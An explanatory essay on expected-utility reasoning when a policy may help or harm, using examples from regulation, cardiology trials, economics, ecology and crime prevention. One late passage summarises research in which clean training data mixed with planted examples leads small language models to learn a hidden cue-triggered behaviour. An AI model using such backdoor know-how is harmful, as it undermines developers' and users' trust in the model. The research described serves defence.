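# Expected-utility reasoning when a policy may help or harm

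## What does expected utility say when the sign of an effect is unknown?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose between actions whose consequences are uncertain. To apply it, a person lists the possible outcomes of each action and gives each outcome two numbers: a utility, for how good or bad it is, and a probability. The person then multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing means to given ends. For a gamble L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the total is:

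EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

When people care directly about a quantity, such as the number of injuries, they can use it unchanged in the sum to get an expected value. To get an expected utility, they first apply a utility function u, which converts the quantity into how much it matters.

The sign of a policy's effect is positive if the policy makes things better than the alternative would have, and negative if it makes them worse. Most policies raise doubt about how much good they will do, but some raise doubt about whether they will do good at all. Stricter emissions standards can make cars more fuel-efficient and so cheaper to drive, which leads people to drive more and affects road safety and congestion. Equipment that removes a pollutant from a factory's smoke can put another one into the water. *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, from the US Environmental Protection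 Agency (EPA, 2024), gives both examples and warns that an incomplete accounting may mislead analysts about the sign of a regulation's net benefits as well as their size.

### Better or worse than what?

An effect has a sign only relative to some alternative, which economists call the baseline. EPA defines it as the analyst's best estimate of how things would develop without the regulation, so the baseline is a forecast and can differ a good deal from the present. Suppose an industry injures 80 people a year now, growth would raise the figure to 120 within ten years, and a safety rule holds it to 100. Relative to the baseline, the rule prevents 20 injuries a year, although a before-and-after comparison would show injuries rising and suggest that the rule failed. A different alternative can also reverse the sign. If the legislature would otherwise have passed a stricter rule that held the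 figure to 90, the milder rule leads to 10 more injuries a year.

An expected-utility calculation treats inaction as one more option with its own outcomes and probabilities, because leaving things alone also has uncertain consequences. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider a clinician who must choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment without knowing whether the patient is ill. Surveillance, the apparent do-nothing option, spares a healthy patient the side effects of treatment but leaves an ill one without help. They also suggest that in climate policy the "safe" option may be to cut emissions aggressively, and that gradual cuts may be more exposed to unpleasant surprises.

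### A rule that may backfire

A regulator must decide whether to adopt a safety rule for a hazardous activity. Without the rule, the activity will cause 100 units of harm. If the rule's mechanism works, operators take more care and harm falls to 60. But the rule also raises costs and may drive the activity to less careful operators whom the regulator cannot reach, in which case harm rises to 160. The regulator's best guess is that the mechanism works with probability 0.65.

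| What happens | Probability | Harm without the rule | Harm with the rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism works | 0.65 | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| The activity moves to less careful operators | 0.35 | 100 | 160 | −60 |

The expected value of the rule, relative to the baseline of not adopting it, is:

0.65 × 40 − 0.35 × 60 = 26 − 21 = +5

On average the rule averts 5 units of harm, although in practice it will either avert 40 or add 60. This average does not depend on the baseline harm of 100. If the regulator did not know whether harm without the rule would be 80 or 120, the average would still be 5, so long as the rule changed harm by the same amounts in either case.

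How likely must success be for the rule to be worth adopting? Write G for the gain if the rule works, L for the loss if it backfires, and p for the probability that it works. The expected value is pG − (1 − p)L. Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = L / (G + L) = 60 / (40 + 60) = 0.6

The regulator should adopt the rule only if the probability of success is above 0.6. Since G and L add up to 100, each percentage point of probability changes the expected harm by one unit, and the estimated probability is five points above the break-even. A regulator who thought success and failure equally likely would expect the rule to add 10 units of harm. The break-even depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. It is one half when the two are equal and about 0.91 when the loss is ten times the gain.

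Doctors have used this reasoning for decades to decide how probable a disease must be before they treat it. Dominitz and Manski credit the early work to two papers by Pauker and Kassirer, from 1975 and 1980. The second, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, adds the option of testing the patient first. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate the original version in *The threshold model revisited*. If B is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and H is how much it harms one who does not, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). With B at 40 and H at 60, the threshold is 0.6 again. Thresholds vary widely in practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that clinicians may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it is lethal and calls for quick action, but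 want near certainty before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

### Is doubt about the sign a reason to hold back?

For a risk-neutral decision-maker (one who cares only about the average result) with firm probabilities, an expected gain of 5 is enough reason to adopt a policy that might make things worse. The 21 units subtracted from 26 already account for the chance of backfiring, so demanding a stronger case because of that chance, as many people would, counts it twice. Many would perhaps also wait until the evidence settles whether the policy helps or harms. Requiring that certainty means setting the break-even probability at 1, but it is below 1 for any finite loss.

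The demand for certainty also gives odd results when the starting point changes. Suppose the rule is already in force and the regulator is considering repeal. Repeal has a 0.65 chance of adding 40 units of harm and a 0.35 chance of averting 60, for an expected value of −5, and the sign of its effect is as uncertain as that of adoption. A regulator who never acts when the sign is in doubt would therefore keep the rule if it already exists and refuse to adopt it if it does not, on the same evidence. Expected value favours having the rule in both cases.

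A regulator who believes that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it can include that belief in the calculation. Djulbegovic and colleagues do something similar for patients, using a multiplier for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against the consequences of the disease. If the regulator counts harm caused by the rule at 1.25 times its size, the loss becomes 75 and the break-even probability rises to 75/115, or about 0.652. That is just above the best guess of 0.65, so a fairly modest extra weight is enough to reverse the choice. The regulator then has to defend that weight as a moral judgement, which would apply equally if the odds were perfectly known.

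Risk aversion can reverse the choice as well. A risk-averse person prefers a sure result to a gamble with the same average. Within expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this attitude amounts to a concave utility function: each further unit of a good thing adds less utility than the one before or, in the case of harm, each further unit hurts more. Suppose the utility of h units of harm is −h²/100. Then the world without the rule has a utility of −100, the world in which the rule works has −36, and the world in which it backfires has −256. The rule's expected utility is:

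0.65 × (−36) + 0.35 × (−256) = −113

This is worse than −100, so the regulator should now reject the rule. In utility terms, the gain is now 64 and the loss 156, which raises the break-even probability to about 0.71.

Risk aversion counts against whichever option has the wider spread of results, and that option may be inaction. For example, a different hazard might cause either 20 or 220 units of harm with equal probability if left alone, while a costly precaution would fix the harm at 125. The precaution makes things worse by 105 units in one case and better by 95 in the other, so the sign of its effect is uncertain and its expected value is −5. With the same utility function, the precaution has a utility of about −156 and inaction has an expected utility of −244, so a risk-averse regulator should act even though a risk-neutral one should not.

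Some philosophers think that a concave utility function misdescribes what many cautious people do. A person might regard every unit of harm as equally bad and still give more weight to what happens in the worse cases. Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, represents this with a risk function r that converts the probability of doing better than the worst case into a weight. The calculation for the safety rule starts at the worst outcome, −60, and adds the 100-unit gap between the two outcomes multiplied by r(0.65). If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the answer is +5, as before. If r squares them, the weight falls to about 0.42 and the rule is worth −17.75, so the regulator would need the better outcome to have a probability of about 0.77 to adopt the rule. Critics object that people who choose this way may fail to carry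 out their own plans and may turn down free information. These look like serious drawbacks for a public body that has to revisit its rules as evidence comes in.

### Known odds, unknown odds and deep uncertainty

The discussion so far has assumed that the 0.65 probability is known. The economist Frank Knight thought it mattered a great deal whether such probabilities are known. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know, from calculation or past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group. Known odds have a practical advantage, because a decision-maker can pool many cases. If a regulator adopted a hundred independent rules, each with a true 0.65 chance of success and the same stakes, the expected result would be 500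 units of harm averted, and the chance of doing net harm would drop from 35% for a single rule to about one in eight for the whole set. Few regulators can do this, because they usually have one rule for one industry and only a guess at its chance of success.

Knight nonetheless accepted that the distinction makes no difference to conduct in a single case. People form an estimate and treat it like any other probability. Expected utility theory leads to the same view by a different argument. Dominitz and Manski consider a clinician who does not know the probability of illness and has only a range of opinions about it. Expected welfare is linear in that probability, so only the average of the opinions affects the choice. Similarly, a regulator who thinks the rule's chance of success is either 0.45 or 0.85, and finds the two equally credible, should act as if sure that it is 0.65.

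Many people do not choose this way, and *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argues that many of them are being reasonable. The best-known example is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. If a bet pays $100 when a chosen colour is drawn, most people prefer to bet on red rather than black. If it pays $100 when either of two colours is drawn, most prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely. Both preferred bets have known odds of winning, one in three for the first and two in three for the second. In Ellsberg's account, people in such situations act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, though they do not actually expect the worst.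 A regulator who lowered 0.65 to 0.59 for this reason would put the value of the rule at −1 and reject it. Whether this adjustment is an error or a sensible response to thin evidence is still disputed, and some who defend it replace the single probability with a set of probabilities.

In the urn problem, everybody knows the colours, the number of balls and the prize. Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where much less is known. The research organisation RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, defines it as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible results. All of these could happen with the safety rule. Engineers and economists might disagree about whether costs push operators out of the regulator's reach. People who agree that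 this can happen might put its probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. And the parties might weigh an injury to a worker differently from an injury to a bystander, which would change the 40 and the 60.

Even if everyone accepts the values, there are three reasons to doubt the +5. First, the causal model may be wrong. The table allows only for the rule working or backfiring, but it might do both in different parts of the industry, or whatever made careful operators safe in the past might have nothing to do with what the rule requires. Second, the evidence may be compatible with probabilities both above and below 0.6, with no good reason to choose 0.65. Third, the table's two rows leave no room for consequences that nobody has thought of.

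## How does a mistaken causal model turn help into harm?

A causal model describes which factors change which others, and in what direction. The regulator's model of the safety rule has two main links: the rule makes operators take more care, and more care reduces harm. Someone could measure both links accurately and still be wrong about the rule if the model leaves out a third link or mistakes a symptom for a cause. Such mistakes have turned expected benefits into harms in medicine, economics and ecology. Famous cases are a biased sample, so they show how an expected benefit can become a harm, but not how often this happens.

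### A better measure and a worse outcome

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, in which the ventricles (the main pumping chambers) contract too early. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts, a heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and extra beats can then turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors in the 1980s had a plausible reason to think these drugs would prevent sudden deaths.

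The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning. Its patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, had at least six extra beats an hour. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's public record, reports that 27 clinical centres began to randomise patients in June 1987. Patients first took the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed went on to the main stage. The researchers then randomly assigned them to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors who was taking what.

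In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. In the final count, after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
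| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% among treated patients and 3.5% among untreated patients, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers kept testing moricizine but stopped that trial early as well. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients without it.

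Extra beats were associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the conclusion that the drugs would save lives also required two assumptions. The first was that the extra beats caused deaths, when they might only have been a sign of the damage that did. The second was that the drugs affected survival only through the extra beats. Unless suppressing the beats was itself harmful, the second assumption must have been false, and the drugs must have had another harmful effect that outweighed any benefit from suppressing the beats. The trial did not identify that effect.

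Philosophers disagree about what the case shows. Howick uses it to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* also sets out the view of Holman, who points to the drug companies' financial interests and thinks the case gives too little support for that preference. On either view, an improvement in a proxy (a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about) was poor evidence about the outcome. A regulator who judged the safety rule by the number of reported near misses could be misled in the same way. The number might fall because operators were taking more care, or because the rule had made them afraid to report.

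### People change what they do

A causal model can also fail because people respond to the policy. The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists at the time forecast the effects of new policies using relationships estimated from past data. Lucas objected that these relationships reflect decisions people made under the old policies, given what they expected then. A new policy changes what people expect, so it can change the relationships the forecast depends on.

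The usual illustration is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In a simple version,

u = u* − b(π − πᵉ)

where u is unemployment, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expect, and u* is the unemployment rate when they expect correctly. While inflation moves unpredictably around a steady average, expectations hardly change, and the data show that an extra point of inflation goes with b points less unemployment. A government might take this as an offer and hold inflation five points higher. Unemployment falls at first. Then workers and firms come to expect the higher inflation, the term in brackets returns to zero, and unemployment goes back to u*. The country is left with five more points of inflation and nothing to show for it. The government's estimate of b may have been accurate all along.

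Lucas's argument does not establish how large the response to a given policy will be, and some responses are small enough to ignore. But a response can reverse a policy's effect even when no one makes a mistake or acts in bad faith. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) construct a case in which correct advice from an AI system leads to worse decisions. A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have one of three conditions. Not treating is worth zero whichever condition the patient has.

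| Patient's condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.3 | +1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 0.6 | −3 |
| Severe | 0.1 | +3 |

Without advice, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests before deciding whom to treat. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 on average, while running the tests reduces the doctor's own payoff by 0.244. Suppose an AI system now tells the doctor, without error, whether the patient is a severe case. The doctor treats all the severe cases, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. For the rest, the odds are two to one that treatment would be harmful, and further tests are no longer worth running, so the doctor treats none of them. The decisions are now worth 0.300 on average, 17.6% less than before. Treating severe patients can contribute at most 0.3, so the original tests must also have identified some low-risk patients who would benefit from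 treatment and who now go untreated.

If the doctor had gone on testing exactly as before, the advice could not have made the decisions worse on average, so an evaluation that assumed unchanged testing would get the sign of the effect wrong. The sign also depends on whether one counts the cost of the tests. With that cost subtracted, the total rises from 0.120 to 0.300, so the doctor gains while the patients lose. Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible conditions, advice never lowers the quality of the final decision, for a broad class of testing costs. They also show that wherever harmful advice is possible, making advice steadily more informative can make decisions worse before it makes them better. These results assume an ideal reasoner. They show that advice can do harm without any laziness or misplaced trust on the user's part, but they are not evidence about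 how often real doctors stop testing too soon.

### The harm moves somewhere else

In the United States, children under two can fly on a parent's lap. Requiring a separate safety seat would make flying safer for them, but many parents would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous. Newman, Johnston and Grossman estimated in 2003 that the rule would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes, but would increase deaths overall if more than roughly 5 to 10% of the families switched to driving. The Federal Aviation Administration decided in 2005 not to require the seats, and gave the extra driving as a reason. Nobody has observed the rule in force, so the claim that it would increase deaths overall depends on a forecast of how many parents would switch.

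The safety rule has the same structure. Path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright developed about a century ago, makes the calculation explicit. The analyst draws an arrow for each direct effect and gives it a number, multiplies the numbers along each path to find that path's effect, and adds these effects to find the total.

Suppose that making the rule one step stricter has a direct effect on accidents of −0.5, because the operators within the regulator's reach take more care. The same step moves 0.8 units of activity to operators outside the regulator's reach, and each unit that moves adds 0.7 accidents. The total effect is:

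−0.5 + (0.8 × 0.7) = −0.5 + 0.56 = +0.06

Accidents rise slightly, although the rule does exactly what its designers wanted at every site they inspect. If the step moves only 0.6 units of activity, the total becomes:

−0.5 + (0.6 × 0.7) = −0.5 + 0.42 = −0.08

Accidents now fall. They would rise if displacement exceeded 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and few regulators could tell 0.6 from 0.8 in advance. A regulator who counted accidents only at inspected sites would report a success in both cases. On this reading, the regulator's 0.65 probability that the rule succeeds is the probability that displacement stays below about 0.71.

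The calculation assumes that effects add up and grow in proportion. The figure of 0.7 may be too high for a mild rule if the most careless operators, who were already causing many accidents, leave first. It may be too low for a strict rule if the careful operators leave last.

### Effects that travel through a network

The safety rule has two paths, and a regulator can think about both, but a food web has so many paths between two species that intuition gives little help. *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs* (Montoya, Woodward and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple case. A predator eats two species, one of which would crowd out the other if left alone. The predator's direct effect on the weaker competitor is negative. But the predator also eats the stronger competitor, and the stronger competitor harms the weaker one. Multiplying these two negative links gives a positive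 path. If that path is strong enough, the weaker species does better with the predator than without it.

To work out the net effect in a whole web, ecologists put all the direct effects into a matrix J, whose entries give the effect of each species on the growth of each other species. If K is the direct push that a disturbance gives to each species, the eventual change in their numbers is:

ΔX = −J⁻¹K

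Inverting the matrix adds up the effects along all the paths between every pair of species, including paths that loop back on themselves. The formula holds for small, lasting disturbances to a system that was in a stable equilibrium.

In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis used models of this kind to study what happens when a single species' death rate rises. Yodzis drew the strengths of the interactions from fixed ranges, since nobody had measured most of them, and followed the effects on that species and on its predators, prey and competitors. Holmes and Kareiva (2000), in *Can We Use Single-Species Measurements to Anticipate Community Consequences of Environmental Contaminants?*, report that an observer would be likely to see either no effect or the opposite of the expected one. One would expect prey to increase when more of their predators die, but in half the cases their numbers did not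 change, and in some they fell. Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, describe the direction of the long-run effects as highly indeterminate and say it was often unclear which species would respond most.

Later work with better data found much the same. Montoya and colleagues analysed nine food webs with fully quantified feeding links, and calculated that predators had a positive net effect on their prey in 40% of predator-prey pairs. Attayde and Hansson ran an experiment, adding three small perch to each of four floating enclosures and comparing them with four enclosures without fish. They counted the direction of an effect as determined only if its probability was at least 90%, and most of the effects on plankton did not meet that standard. All the effects that did were increases, and after 28 days they included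 faster growth of the animal plankton as a whole, which such fish eat.

Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) found in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge* that with only about 25 interactions between pairs of species, uncertainty about the strengths of those interactions quickly overwhelms predictions of an effect's sign. Rough estimates of the strengths still gave better predictions than knowing only whether each interaction was positive or negative.

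Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, argue that Yodzis's approach exaggerates the problem because it treats the strengths of the links between species as arbitrary. In nature, body size governs how much animals eat and how fast they grow. When Iles and Novak built this into their models, most links were weak, a few were very strong, and disturbances did not spread as far. Webs with more links between species were also easier to predict. Giordano and Altafini (2017), in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, show that in some kinds of network, including those in which all the species help one another, the signs of the direct links are enough to determine the sign of the net effect.

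Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013), in *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, modelled the introduction of the peacock bass, a predatory fish, to Gatun Lake in Panama. Their rough model used general rules about body size instead of local measurements. It predicted the right direction of change for nine of the twelve groups of species, judged against what other researchers had observed in the lake. It was wrong about a seabird, a cichlid and a group of small fish, in each case probably because it got the strength of an indirect effect wrong.

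Nine out of twelve is far better than guessing, and a regulator whose model had a similar record would have good reason to use it. But the ecologists had a map of who eats whom and a law that relates appetite to size, while someone predicting how an industry will respond to a new rule often has neither.

### Comparing groups that were different to begin with

An analyst reading past data can also mistake a harmful treatment for a helpful one, or the reverse, because of confounding: the people or firms that received the treatment differed from those that did not. In Simpson's paradox, a striking form of confounding, a treatment does better in every subgroup but worse overall.

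A standard example comes from a 1986 paper by Charig, Webb and colleagues, which compared open surgery for kidney stones with a newer procedure that removes the stones through a small puncture in the skin. The table gives the number of successes out of patients treated.

| | Open surgery | Puncture procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
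| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Surgery has the higher success rate for both small and large stones, but the lower rate overall. Large stones are harder to treat, and three quarters of the surgical patients had them, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who had the puncture procedure. To remove this difference, one can estimate each treatment's success rate for the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. Applying that share to both treatments gives surgery a success rate of 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73%, or about 83%, and the puncture procedure about 78%, nearly the reverse of their original overall rates.

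Comparing finer groups can make an estimate better or worse, depending on the variable that defines the groups. Patients had large or small stones before anyone chose a treatment, so comparing patients with stones of the same size is fairer. Displacement, by contrast, is a result of the safety rule. An analyst who compared only industries with equal displacement would hold one of the rule's own effects fixed, and would find −0.5 when the true total was +0.06. The analyst can't tell from a table of numbers alone which kind of variable it contains. Telling them apart requires a causal model, which may itself be in doubt. Even with the right model, the groups may differ in ways nobody recorded, although analysts can calculate how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to reverse the result.

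### What a randomised trial settles

Random assignment deals with confounding. If a coin decides who gets surgery, neither the size of the stone nor anything else about the patient, recorded or not, can influence the choice. Chance differences between the groups remain, but statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be. A trial also measures the combined effect of every path from treatment to outcome, including paths that nobody has thought of. The arrhythmia trial could therefore show that two drugs were killing people when no one could explain how.

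A trial establishes the average effect on the outcome it measured, among the people who took part and over the time it ran. Applying the result to other people requires further argument. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the arrhythmia trial's result to patients it never studied, such as those with diseased heart muscle who have not had a heart attack. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* goes further, concluding that the excess deaths do not carry over to people whose abnormal rhythms begin above the ventricles. It cites a comparison in which 236 such patients on flecainide survived about as well over six years as 154 patients from a research clinic. This comparison does not establish the conclusion, because the patients were not randomly assigned, the records of those on flecainide came from a drug company, and groups of this size could conceal a moderate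 increase in deaths. It does give some reason to doubt that the drug is equally dangerous to everyone.

A trial can also mislead about what happens when a policy applies to everybody. Suppose the regulator tests the safety rule on a random half of the operators, and all the displaced activity goes to the other half. With the stronger displacement, accidents fall by 0.5 in the regulated half and rise by 0.56 in the unregulated half. Comparing the two halves would suggest that the rule prevented 1.06 accidents, when it actually added 0.06. Careful randomisation does not prevent this error, because the rule also affects accidents in the control group.

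One solution is to randomise whole areas and vary how many people in each receive the treatment. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used this design to study help for young jobseekers in France (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2013). Those who received the help were more likely to find stable work, but partly because other jobseekers in the same area became less likely to find it. An ordinary trial would have counted those losses as part of the benefit to the people who were helped. This design still misses harm outside the areas in the trial, which could occur if the safety rule drove operators abroad.

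Slow effects are harder to catch. Attayde and Hansson cite Yodzis's rule of thumb that a food-web experiment should last at least twice as long as a generation of its longest-lived prey, so that the system has time to settle. They acknowledge that their own 28-day experiment fell well short. If operators need five years to move out of the regulator's reach, a two-year trial of the safety rule will mostly measure the extra care and miss the displacement. The arrhythmia drugs caused harm within months, but drugs that prevented deaths in the first year and weakened the heart over the next ten would have passed the same trial.

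AI researchers can control their experiments much more closely than doctors or regulators can, and they still find effects that reverse when the setting changes. One example involves poisoned training data, in which somebody has planted examples to teach a model a hidden behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data, which seems an obvious remedy because it dilutes the poisoned examples, can cause models to learn the hidden behaviour. Models that they trained on a set of poisoned examples alone learned little or nothing of it. When they mixed the same examples with clean ones of a similar kind, the models learned to produce the behaviour whenever a particular cue appeared.

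Clarke and colleagues propose a form of confounding as the explanation. In the poisoned examples, the cue always appears together with an ordinary task, so nothing in the data shows which of the two goes with the behaviour, and training tends to attach it to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the cue or the behaviour, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the cue. Unrelated clean data generally had a weaker effect or none, and in earlier studies by other researchers, clean data had sometimes weakened the poison, as one would expect. A developer who tested the poisoned examples separately could have correctly found them harmless in that setting. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with small language models and poisoned data they made themselves, so their result may not carry over to the largest systems.

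## Why do chosen policies turn out worse than estimated?

Researchers have counted the results of ordinary trials in crime prevention, medicine and website design. These counts give a regulator a base rate, the share of similar policies that helped or harmed, which famous cases like the arrhythmia trial cannot provide. A base rate is especially useful when the regulator has picked one policy out of several, because the highest estimate of benefit is often too high.

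### How often do interventions do harm?

The criminologist Joan McCord complained that evaluators asked whether a programme worked but seldom whether it made things worse. *When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) followed this up by counting harmful effects in 15 reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, a network whose reviewers try to find every sound study of a question, published or not. The reviews covered 574 studies with control groups, all of programmes for individuals, from parent training to boot camps. Of 645 effects on offending, 232 were desirable, 391 were null and 22 (3.4%) were harmful.

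An effect counted as harmful if participants did worse than the control group by a statistically significant margin, one that chance alone would rarely produce. With the usual 5% threshold, 645 programmes with no effect would still yield about 16 significantly harmful results, so some of the 22 may be due to chance. But a small study can easily miss real harm, and its result is then recorded as null. Ten of the 22 studies also found good or neutral effects on other outcomes.

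Fifteen of the 22 harmful programmes were reported in dissertations or unpublished government reports, so someone who read only journals would have found seven. Harm also varied by type of programme, appearing in 5 of 32 studies of boot camps, 5 of 154 studies of drug courts, and none of the studies of mentoring or cognitive-behavioural therapy. A regulator would therefore learn more from a few similar policies than from crime prevention as a whole.

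Later reviews agree that the average programme helps a little. *The 40-year debate* (Pappas and Dent, 2021) combined 48 meta-analyses and reviews of programmes for young offenders, and found a correlation of −0.09 between taking part and reoffending. If half of all young offenders reoffended and half took part in a programme, about 45% of participants would reoffend, compared with 55% of the rest. *Letting Work What Works* (Meulen, Koning and colleagues, 2025) looked at Dutch programmes that a national institute had certified as showing first signs of effectiveness. The average benefit was again small, but social skills training and two family-based programmes did not seem to work.

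Welsh and Rocque left out programmes that target places, such as extra policing of a few dangerous streets. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examines 17 reviews of these programmes and concludes that the large majority reduce crime, by modest to moderate amounts, without pushing much of it into nearby areas. This is somewhat reassuring for a regulator worried about displacement, although businesses may move more or less easily than street robbers. A fall in crime can also hide other kinds of harm. Weisburd, Petersen and Fay (2024) found that police stop-and-frisk policies cut crime by about 13%, but the people stopped had worse mental and physical health and reported more delinquency.

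Medicine has more trials, and some public funders keep a complete list of those they start, so disappointing results stay on record. *New treatments versus established treatments in randomized trials*, by Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, covers four such series, with 743 trials and 297,744 patients. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and few did much better. On average, the death rate was about 5% lower with the new treatments. The near-even split partly reflects which treatments get tested, since doctors may ethically assign patients at random only when they don't know which treatment is better. The sample made up less than 1% of all randomised trials.

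*Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* reports similar figures for 51 trials funded by a British public programme. The new treatment did better in 61% of 85 comparisons, but was significantly better in only 19% and significantly worse in 5%.

A trial's outcome seems to depend partly on who runs it. *Treatment Success in Cancer* reports that investigators judged the new treatment superior in 80% of trials by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and in 44% of trials by a publicly sponsored Canadian group. The gap was narrower on a stricter measure, with 42% of the company's trials and 25% of the public ones finding a statistically significant result in favour of the new treatment. The company may have tested better drugs, but some of the difference probably comes from how generously the investigators interpreted their results.

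These figures mostly concern the outcome that each treatment was supposed to improve, and reviewers check for other harms less often. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, sampled reviews from Cochrane, the medical counterpart of the Campbell Collaboration. Of 1,567 interventions compared with placebo, no treatment or usual care, 87 (5.6%) had high-quality evidence of a benefit. The reviews quantified harms for only 577 interventions and found significant harm from 127, which is 8% of all the interventions but 22% of the 577. Many of these harms are presumably side effects that a patient might accept to get the benefit, so 22% is not the share of treatments that do more harm than good.

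Companies that run websites test changes by showing them to a random half of their visitors, a method known as A/B testing. Microsoft tested ideas that had all seemed good enough to build, and *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reported that about a third improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no clear difference and a third made it worse.

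| | Clearly better | No clear difference | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prevention (Welsh and Rocque) | 36% | 61% | 3% |
| British publicly funded medical trials | 19% | 76% | 5% |
| Changes to Microsoft websites (Kohavi and colleagues) | about a third | about a third | about a third |

Bigger experiments can detect smaller benefits and harms, so these results don't show that software designers do harm ten times as often as criminologists. One of the Microsoft tests covered a million visitors, while the harmful crime studies of adults averaged about 830 participants. If someone repeated the crime studies with a million people each, many of the null results would become small benefits or small harms, but nobody knows how many of each.

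### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey started a programme, known as Scared Straight, to frighten teenagers away from crime. Young people who had been in trouble, or seemed likely to be, visited the prison and heard an aggressive account of life inside, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 participants had stayed out of trouble for three months, and more than 30 jurisdictions soon copied the programme. In *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) suggest that it appealed to people because it was tough, it gave prisoners a way to do some good, and one version in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant.

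The film had no comparison group. If 17 similar teenagers had stayed at home, perhaps all of them would have kept out of trouble for three months, in which case the visit did harm. In 1967 the Michigan corrections department had already run a randomised experiment in which boys who toured a prison did significantly worse afterwards than those who did not. The experiment had only 60 participants, and its report was never formally published. In 1982 the criminologist James Finckenauer published a randomised trial of the New Jersey programme itself, in which participants were more likely to be arrested than the control group.

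Petrosino and colleagues found nine randomised or nearly randomised trials, conducted in eight American states between 1967 and 1992. They involved 946 young people, almost all male, with average ages of 15 to 17. Seven of the trials had usable official records of reoffending. The Cochrane version of the review, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2013), estimates that participants' odds of reoffending were 1.68 times those of the control groups (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30% of the control group reoffended, for example, about 42% of the participants would have.

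The reviewers checked whether one or two weak studies were responsible for the harmful result. When they excluded a trial that had assigned participants badly, the ratio fell from 1.68 to 1.47. When they instead excluded a trial that had lost many of its participants, it rose to 1.96, and excluding both left it at 1.68. All three results were statistically significant. But only two of the seven trials showed significant harm individually, and Welsh and Rocque list the other five as null effects, so a regulator who read each trial separately would have seen mostly inconclusive results.

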